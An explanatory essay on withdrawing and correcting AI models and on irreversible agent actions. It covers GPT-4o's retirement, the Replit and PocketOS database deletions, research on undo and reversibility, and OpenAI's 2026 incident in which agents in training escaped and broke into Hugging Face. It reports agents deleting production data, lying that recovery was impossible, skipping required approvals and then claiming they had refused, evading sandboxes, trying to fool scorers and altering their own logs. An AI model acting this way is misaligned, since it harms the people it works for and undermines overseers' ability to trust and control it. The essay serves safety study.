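Some people saw the campaign itself as a warning. They argued, VentureBeat reports, that GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that users resisted its retirement. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. If this view is right, training a model to please people also makes it harder to withdraw, and the people it affects most will object the loudest.

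That danger is real, but it explains only part of what happened. Someone whose business relied on GPT-4o had an ordinary reason to object to losing it overnight, and a person can like a model's style without depending on it. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts over eight months, argues that a newer version does not necessarily replace an older one for the people who use it. OpenAI cited both the model's warmth and users' need for time to move their work when it explained why it brought GPT-4o back.

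OpenAI was always technically able to withdraw GPT-4o, but doing so had become riskier for its business. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Employees also had a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company in that position has a strong reason to wait for more evidence before withdrawing a popular model.

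OpenAI reduced the risk without removing GPT-4o. In September 2025, it began switching sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Some users resented this too, but it was a more limited step than withdrawing GPT-4o.

### A framework for correcting deployed models

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, anticipated much of this two years earlier. They argued that tests before release will miss some dangers, and that users will find ways to make a released model more capable. Developers should therefore prepare a range of responses:

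- **Restrict users.** Block particular people or groups, or allow only those on an approved list.
- **Limit the amount of use.** Cap the number of prompts per hour, for example, or the number of users.
- **Restrict abilities.** Filter dangerous outputs, stop users from fine-tuning the model, or shorten the text it can take into account.
- **Restrict uses.** Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser.
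- **Shut the model down.** Withdraw it from the market, cut the power to its servers or, in the extreme case, destroy it.

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which unexpectedly makes the model useful for running autonomous agents, and people use the agents to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, while it tracks down those responsible. Limited responses like this are less disruptive than a shutdown, so a company can use them earlier and on weaker evidence.

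O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what evidence should trigger each response and to write down who has the authority to act. In another scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests while the chief executive is asleep. An automatic limit suspends most access once more than 3% of responses get poor ratings, and the head of the security team then orders a full shutdown without waiting for approval. A trigger based on ratings would probably have failed with GPT-4o, because users in the trial had rated the flattering answers highly.

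Other parts of the framework fit GPT-4o better. O'Brien and colleagues describe the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. Under a similar rule at OpenAI, the team that found HH too flattering could have stopped the release. The framework also allows for withdrawing earlier versions when it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem, a question OpenAI faced with GG.

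Customers also need to prepare for a model's withdrawal. A hospital or power company that relies on a model needs a fallback, such as an older model, conventional software or human operators, and its contract must let the developer withdraw the model without a ruinous penalty. These arrangements suit practical tasks, where the customer can test in advance whether the substitute works. They would have done less for people who regarded GPT-4o as a friend, since OpenAI had already given them a substitute that was more capable in most respects and it had not satisfied them.

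The framework faces several other obstacles. Some failures happen too fast for people to respond. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Automatic responses are faster, but sensitive triggers produce false alarms, and staff who see too many of them start to ignore the real ones. None of the responses works on a model whose weights are public or stolen. A company that withdraws a model may also lose customers to less careful competitors.

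A model becomes harder to withdraw over time, as more people rely on it for more important things. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people relied on either. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI first removed it. This is a reason to look hardest for faults in the first days after a release, when withdrawing a model disrupts users least.

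Experts generally think corrections of this kind are feasible. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists on 27 safety measures, including staged release and restrictions on a model's abilities and uses. At least 91% considered each measure technically possible. However, only about 8% of respondents worked in industry, and all respondents were asked to assume that the law required the measures and that competent regulators oversaw them.

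Law and company policy have adopted parts of the framework. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks are unacceptable. When Anthropic recalled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it shut them down for everyone, because a company can't restrict only certain users unless it knows who they are. It then restored access to Mythos 5 first for a list of approved organizations, as O'Brien and colleagues had suggested for such cases.

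OpenAI has adopted some of the arrangements for customers. It now promises developers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, recommends a replacement for each one, and advises against relying on preview versions for critical work. OpenAI can shorten the notice when safety requires it, so it can still withdraw a dangerous model quickly. Its promise to block releases based on testers' judgment comes closest to Toyota's cord. But in its two accounts of the April update, the company did not name a level of complaints that would trigger a rollback or say which testers could stop a release on their own authority.

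## AI agents and actions that cannot be undone

Withdrawing a faulty model, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, prevents it from doing further harm. But an AI agent may already have deleted files, moved money or sent messages, and someone has to undo each action separately. Whether this is possible depends largely on what people set up beforehand.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code on request. He had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's account, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran destructive commands on the production database, which held the business's real data. Lemkin had not realized that the agent had direct access to that database while developing the app.

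The agent later wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds," Fortune (2025) reported. It also falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin soon posted that the rollback had worked, according to LatestLY, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already listed database changes as reversible by rollback.

The agent's false statement that the data could not be recovered could have done more damage than the deletion. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, says it typically keeps the history of those databases for up to seven days. If Lemkin had believed the agent for longer than that, he might have lost the data permanently. In the recovery condition, a false statement like this lengthens the time to decide.

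Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. He also said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit then began separating development databases from production ones, at first in a test version. According to Replit's current documentation, each published app gets its own production database.

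### PocketOS: backups on the same disk

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its production database to an AI agent even though it had a separate test system. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the test system when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, but the volume held the production database. Jer Crane, the company's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to Railway took nine seconds to delete the database and all the backups kept with it.

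Several precautions failed together. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The agent found an access token that, unknown to PocketOS, could delete production storage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that Railway's system did not ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data. Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model.

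PocketOS was down for 30 hours and began rebuilding its records by hand. The data was eventually recovered, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, which also warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive with helping to restore it, so PocketOS needed outside help to reverse the loss. Restoring the data also could not undo the disruption to customers, who had spent a day without a working booking system.

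### "Undo" and "damage confinement"

The idea of building an undo function around a language-model agent goes back to *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Until then people had mostly checked an agent's proposed action before it ran, which often meant reading unfamiliar code. Patil and colleagues thought it was much easier to let the action run and look at the result. That is safe only if the user can reverse a bad result (which they called "undo") or has limited in advance how bad it can be ("damage confinement").

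The GoEX software offers two kinds of undo. In the first, the language model writes a reverse command for each command, such as one that deletes a row the original command added. GoEX can test the pair on a tiny mock database and record whether the reversal worked. The second kind uses existing tools. For a database, GoEX keeps the change provisional until the user accepts it, and for files it uses Git, a system that stores earlier versions. The second kind guarantees that changes can be reversed, but it uses extra storage and can make other users of the database wait.

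GoEX restricts an agent's permissions for actions that cannot be undone. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or order a pizza but not access the bank account. *GoEX* describes a design and reports no measurements of how often the undo works.

Engineers can combine these ideas with others that are much older than AI agents. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to change its prices:

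1. The agent writes and tries out the change on a test copy of the database, using a password that works nowhere else.
2. Before anything touches the live system, other software takes a snapshot and stores it where the agent cannot delete it.
3. The agent makes the change in the live database as an open transaction, which the database can still discard completely.
4. A person looks at the new prices and either commits the transaction or cancels it.
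5. If the shop later finds that some prices were wrong, it corrects them and refunds customers who paid too much. The refund is a compensating action, since the original sale still happened.

Good evidence supports the first step. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Replit incident offline in two versions, one where the app's tests ran on the production database and one where they ran on a temporary database. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 with a separate one. PocketOS shows that the separation has to include passwords and tokens.

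Restoring a snapshot is safest before other people have built on the changed state. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with small text files, restoring the whole snapshot erased a person's later edits in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit when the person had changed a different paragraph. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

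### How newer systems performed

Later systems extend undo to long chains of actions. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two. SagaLLM, from 2025, prepares a compensating action for each step while it plans the work, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight. STRATUS keeps its actions in a stack, and a separate undo agent reverses a batch of them if a severity measure shows that the batch made things worse.

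POLAR, a system built by Kang and colleagues, checks whether an agent's change can be reversed before allowing it. People first list which tools can reverse which others, and how much is lost in doing so. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse it and scores each action from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible). The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring action, and POLAR blocks the change if that score is below 0.8.

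Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. It raised average task scores in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Airline scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the six models. They fell for the two strongest models, whose shop scores also fell by more than half, in one case from 0.46 to 0.21. A simpler system they adapted from SagaLLM raised average scores in 7 of the 18 combinations.

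These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so a system that correctly stops a disaster may get no credit for it. The pattern still makes sense. Blocking a weak agent's actions often helps because the agent makes many mistakes. A strong agent is usually right, so a rule that blocks every action with no clear way to undo it mostly blocks actions that customers wanted.

Asking a person for approval has a similar drawback. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, five models caused no harm when a simulated user had to confirm their actions. But one of them, GPT-5.6-luna, finished its task in only 7 of 27 such sessions, compared with 94 of 234 without any defense. Waghmare and Sufi applied their own approval rules to replays of 770 harmless tasks that agents had completed. Only 119 would have run without a request for approval. People who get that many requests will probably start approving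 them without reading them.

### Measuring what an agent can no longer reach

Researchers had a mathematical account of reversibility before language-model agents existed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues studied agents that learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Such an agent will break a vase on its way to a goal if its reward does not account for the vase. The researchers penalized the agent for losing options, so they did not have to list every object worth protecting.

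The reachability of a state *s* from a state *x* measures how easily the agent could get from *x* to *s*:

**R(x; s) = max E[γ^N]**

*N* is the number of steps the agent needs to reach *s*, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. If the agent can never reach *s*, the value is 0. The discount γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.35, so slow repairs count for less than quick ones. With γ = 1, only the chance of ever reaching it matters.

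The penalty compares the agent's new state *x* with a baseline *b*, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step:

**d = (1/|S|) Σ max(0, R(b; s) − R(x; s))**

The sum is over all states in the set S, and |S| is the number of states. Only losses count, so an agent cannot offset breaking a vase by opening a door somewhere else. The designer multiplies *d* by a weight β and subtracts the result from the agent's reward.

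Here is a small example, with a vase between the agent and its goal:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Vase | Goal |
| Empty | Empty | Empty |

The agent moves one square at a time and breaks the vase if it enters the vase's square. It can stand on any of the other five squares while the vase is whole and on all six once the vase is broken, which makes 11 possible states. With γ = 1, the agent can reach all 11 from the start. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the six with a broken vase. It has lost five states, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45.

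Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 points and each move subtracts 1. The straight path takes two moves and scores 8. The detour along the bottom row takes four moves and scores 6, and it incurs no penalty because all 11 states stay reachable. If the scoring includes no penalty, the agent takes the straight path and breaks the vase. The penalty lowers the straight path's score to 8 − 0.45β, so the agent takes the detour if β is above 4.4.

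This calculation works for a toy grid because someone can list all the states, which nobody can do for a company's computer systems. The formula also treats every lost state as equally important, so the designer would still have to specify that losing a customer's medical history is worse than losing a draft.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimated reversibility without listing states. They trained a classifier to predict which of two moments from an agent's past experience came first. A near-certain prediction suggests that the change between the two moments cannot be undone. For example, a vase is always whole before it is broken, so the classifier learns to predict that order with near certainty. An agent can cross a doorway in either direction, so either order is about equally likely.

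Researchers built two kinds of agent that used an estimate of whether a move could be undone. One kind lost reward for moves that looked irreversible, which discouraged it from exploring them. The other kind was blocked from making such moves if the estimate passed a threshold. In simple simulated tasks, the agents learned behavior that never failed and had no side effects, even without seeing the reward. The method also helped in Sokoban, a puzzle in which pushing a box into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

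*When to Ask for Help* (2022) used a similar classifier to detect when an agent had probably got stuck and needed a person to step in. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticized the 2021 method for looking only a fixed distance ahead and applying one threshold everywhere. The 2025 paper replaced the classifier with a running estimate from experience and added an explicit rollback.

All of these methods learn from experience, which is a serious drawback outside a simulation. An agent would have to delete some databases, or at least watch others do it, to learn that deletion can't be undone. Language models have already learned such facts from text, but that knowledge may not affect what they do.

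### Do agents notice that an action is irreversible?

Common benchmarks don't measure this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that the benchmarks it discusses count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, and don't check whether the agent recorded any way to reverse it. Several studies from 2026 tested this more directly, mostly on models that are now at least a generation old.

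*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that means the agent should refuse or ask before acting. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded correctly to both tasks in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models responded correctly to 81% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59% of those where they should have refused or asked.

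About half of the pairs asked the agent to change something, and the rest only asked for information. Among pairs whose ordinary version a model had handled correctly, it held back when it should have in 57% of the tasks that changed something and 59% of those that only asked for information. If models had taken the consequences into account, the first figure should have been higher. Seven models canceled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

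Newer models are better at checking before an irreversible action when they have a clue that something is missing. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take irreversible actions, such as canceling a named person's reservation. The search results showed one matching reservation but gave the total as two. Thirty-six earlier agents went ahead in 54% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models never did, because they always opened the second record first. When the results gave no hint of a second match, these three models acted in 93% to 100% of runs, though it is hard to fault them for that.

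Zhao and colleagues also gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool for undoing the action. Agents that had been holding back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted despite the second match, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. An undo tool is little use to someone who doesn't know that anything may need undoing, so adding one can increase the risk if the agent acts more often without telling the user about its doubts.

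Passing a test once is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models repeatedly on 20 office tasks and checked the database after each run. In one task, the agent had to wait for a review board's approval before changing a computer system. Models from all six families in the study skipped the approval at least once, but no model caused damage on every run of any task. Khurdi counts the skipped approval as irreversible damage because resetting the record does not supply the missing approval. Other damage was irreversible in the ordinary sense, such as deleted records that the available tools could not restore.

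Claude Opus 4.6 skipped the approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test would miss the problem 84% of the time, and a tester would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Models from one family made the forbidden change and then reported that they had refused. A grader who read only the agent's final message would have marked those runs as safe.

Wang and colleagues' study is the closest to real accidents. They used AI agents to turn news reports and companies' accounts of incidents into 108 offline simulations, most of which had a matching version without the supposed cause. Five current models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the matching versions. On a subset of the simulations, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, repeated the harm in 12% of sessions, while the other five did so in 15% to 35%.

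The models seldom seemed to detect the danger before they acted. In 164 harmful sessions by two of them, the agent's text never mentioned the danger beforehand, although in 64 of those sessions the agent had already read evidence of it. In a simulation based on a real deletion of photos, agents copied cloud placeholders, which stand in for files stored elsewhere, and then deleted the originals. Two commercial coding agents made this mistake in every session, but in the Replit simulation both asked for permission and did no harm.

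Specific warnings reduced harm. When a note after each tool's output named both the danger and its consequence, for example that running the tests would wipe the production database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions and the other models in up to 62%. With an irrelevant note of the same length, the rates were 83% to 98%. Repeating a rule, as Lemkin did, made little difference. But only someone who already knows about the danger can write a specific warning, and a person who knows that the tests wipe the production database would do better to fix the tests.

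### Actions without an inverse

*Revisable by Design* calls an action reversible if another action, its inverse, puts the world back exactly as it was. Sent messages, leaked data, many payments and physical injuries have no inverse. A card payment may be refundable, but Wang and colleagues include a case in which an agent sent $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet, and getting that money back would normally depend on whoever received it. If a robot breaks someone's arm, its owner can only help and compensate the injured person.

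Better backups will therefore fix only part of the problem. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalog that caused harm in real use, 32 were mainly losses of data, which a good backup might have reversed, but 10 were disclosures of data, which a backup cannot undo.

When an action cannot be undone, the remaining protection is to do it less often, on a smaller scale or later. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that an early irreversible step also limits later corrections. An agent changing someone's flight should confirm the new seat before it cancels the old one, and an agent sending a mailing can send ten messages and wait for complaints before sending ten thousand. These precautions don't make the action reversible, but they reduce the harm if something goes wrong.

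Banning irreversible actions would leave most agents with very little to do. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that change anything, they classed 115 as irreversible and only 31 as exactly reversible by the agent's user. By these labels, an agent limited to exactly reversible changes would lose about 85% of the tools that change anything, including nearly every way of contacting another person. The labels are drafts, and when one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, he agreed with about half and mostly wanted stricter ones.

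A badly designed ban on irreversible actions could also make an agent interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that has to keep its starting state reachable has a reason to take the sushi away. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the agent removes that reason, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the agent is then also not penalized for letting someone else make an irreversible mistake.

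## OpenAI's 2026 pauses and proposed waiting periods for internal use

Staging a model's public release does not prevent harm the model can do while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. Over the next few months, OpenAI interrupted training several times and held back a model it had planned to release. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal waiting period before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

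METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) described the gap eighteen months before the break-in. METR argued that internal use could pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model's weights exposes them to theft. It wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, rather than mainly before release.

The gap between internal use and public release can last for months. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes post by one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, Anthropic began using a first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. That was six weeks before the first Glasswing partners got access and fifteen weeks before the public got a model of the same class.

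### Eleven days before the alarm

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed at about this time |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a hacking evaluation, but they advised that it did not have to stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline, added protections and resumed the tests |
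| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in and told Hugging Face |

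Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the work in 13 hours. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 agents took part, with hundreds joining within hours of an early success. The alarm came eleven days after the agents reached the internet and six days after the break-in ended. As for the condition for recovery, detection alone took far longer than the harm did. A faster decision on 19 July would have helped Hugging Face very little.

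But OpenAI had earlier chances to act. It knew in late May that agents were getting out, and on 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and let it continue. In early July it fixed the faults it had found and restarted the tests within two days. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant it was that the agents were messaging each other. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. So its first failure was in its decisions, and the slow detection in July was a further failure.

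OpenAI also did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated on the internal use of its strongest models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The evaluation ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products because the testers wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. Removing a model's own restrictions for that purpose is reasonable, but it makes monitoring from outside the model more important. When OpenAI later ran its usual review system on some of the recorded sessions, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

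### What OpenAI and Hugging Face could restore

OpenAI could repair its own machines. Within hours of identifying the problem on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and it began rebuilding the compromised systems. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials.

OpenAI took longer to find everything. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that all work with the family of models mainly responsible had stopped, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a version of a model saved at some point in its training. This shows that a company can lose track of where its models are running even when it controls every copy.

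The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and one agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face could make stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but it could not make the copied code and data private again. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei said in his September essay that the incident had caused little tangible damage, but warned that more capable systems behaving this way could do far more.

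### Which accounts are independent

Hugging Face published an account on 29 July, using evidence from its own systems. It is the most independent of the main accounts, but Hugging Face could not see what had happened inside OpenAI.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They reached their own conclusions but depended on OpenAI for the evidence. They found that the agents in the break-in were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Contrary to a common account, the agents were not looking for the answers to their test, which they already had a way of producing. Some of them also altered records of their own actions.

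The review's dates exclude the warnings in May and June and the slow detection after 13 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about both. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued the company and that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The allegation is unproven, but a court could obtain evidence that OpenAI did not choose to share. European regulators may have less power here. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the EU's rules may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blames.

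### Pauses in training and a model held back

OpenAI did not stop everything at once. It held back different parts of its work for different periods:

| Start, in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until it had checked each kind of work |
| After the July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
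| 7 August | Internal work with its next model, Astra, that did not meet new security rules | Until the work met them |
| Announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| After 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

The August restrictions were partly a response to the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains the other reason, which was that Astra might have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. On 6 August the company concluded that it could no longer rule this out for Astra, which had played no part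 in the break-in. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, it tightened security before it was sure the model had reached the threshold. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used the pauses to isolate risky work more strictly, extend its monitoring and set new response times. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the models it monitors, so a developer under pressure would save a lot of computation by cutting it.

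OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects on-call staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it unless they could show that it was harmless.

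A stop order also takes effect quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. If every step meets its target, the response takes about an hour after monitoring detects the problem. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system and got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time, but the replay was an easy test because OpenAI had built the system after studying this incident.

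A harder case came on 20 September, when a model in training got past the network isolation and reached the internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Detection had improved greatly since July, but containment had failed again two months after OpenAI began strengthening it. The company's safety margin therefore now depends heavily on the monitoring, and a future model that learned to hide its actions from the monitors could remove much of that margin at once.

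GPT-6.1 Astra shows that good test results for one version of a model may be weak evidence about the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, called the earlier version, Astra, the company's most aligned model to date. OpenAI had run tests based on the July incident, without its usual safeguards, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra attempted none. Four weeks later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

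Withholding a finished model is about the safest use of a staged release, since no outsider depends on the model yet and there are no copies to recall. The company loses sales and some of its lead over competitors. But withholding protects people only from what the model would do after release. Unless the developer also restricts internal use, its staff can still use the model.

### Three stages, with a review before each step

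OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, applies staging to the model's life before release:

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in isolated environments. Training takes place without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weaknesses.
2. **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work. It may get access to the internet, the company's messages and its code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring.
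3. **External deployment.** People and organizations outside the company can use the model.

A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. The order makes sense because a model has the fewest permissions during training, when OpenAI knows least about its alignment. The scheme also treats internal deployment as a separate decision. Under a policy focused on public release, a company might give a model access to its whole code base with less scrutiny than it would give a new chatbot.

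OpenAI also wants structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a written, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that such cases cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI conducts the reviews itself. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company has given four outside organizations, including METR, access to some of its internal systems, which should make a careless review easier to expose. METR's work will cover OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These organizations can report what they find, but OpenAI decides whether a model proceeds.

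The published scheme also sets no minimum time at any stage. A review can take as long as the evidence requires, which is sensible if the company is willing to be slow. A waiting period is cruder, but it does not depend on that willingness, and outsiders can check it by comparing dates.

### What the waiting periods would block

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development without pausing it. He proposes a wait mainly because he worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones. Companies already use AI for some of this work, and Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei thinks today's models can't build a successor without people, but models may be able to soon.

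He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that it would apply only to companies developing the most advanced models. Anthropic already follows a shorter waiting period of its own. AI Futures Notes suggests that companies instead release a model publicly before using it for internal AI research.

| Proposal | What starts the clock | What the rule blocks | Exceptions |
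|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | A new model much more capable than earlier ones | Using it to advance the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency extends the wait | Safety work |
| Anthropic's own rule | A newly trained model that advances the frontier | Using it for research on future models for 14 days | Safety work |
| AI Futures Notes | No fixed period; the block ends at public release | Using a model that can nearly or fully automate AI research for that purpose inside the company | None stated |

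A legal waiting period would need a precise starting date, but a model has no obvious one, because developers save many checkpoints during training and staff can use one while training continues. One solution is to start the period when the developer files a particular checkpoint with an outside auditor. The auditor could then confirm that the model the company uses after 90 days is the one people have been studying. The rule would also have to specify whether the wait begins again if the company trains the model further during that time.

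It would also have to define "much more capable" so that a company could not avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps. Anthropic's rule mostly avoids this problem because it covers any new model that advances the frontier. But Anthropic can change the rule, and Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays Reuters' observation that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

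AI Futures Notes raises a concern about delaying only public release. If an AI system with harmful goals automates research inside a company, it can shape its successors before the public sees any of them, and by the time the company considers releasing one, it may be too late to intervene. Delaying release would then widen the gap between what the company has and what the rest of society knows about, without delaying the internal research that creates the danger. The post is tentative and accepts that early release would help other developers speed up their own research, but its point about timing supports placing the wait before internal AI research, as Amodei does.

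### How far models advance during a wait

During a waiting period, people can still build the next model, with help from older models that have completed their own waiting periods. If development continues at its current pace, with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.1 in 14 days, 1.5 in 60 days and 1.8 in 90 days.

So when a company finishes studying a model for 90 days, its newest model may have about 1.8 times the time horizon. The actual growth would probably be somewhat lower, since the current pace includes help from the newest models, which the rule would withdraw. The study would still be useful because the newest model would have to wait too. The AI systems doing capability research would always be at least 90 days old, and people would have had that long to examine each of them.

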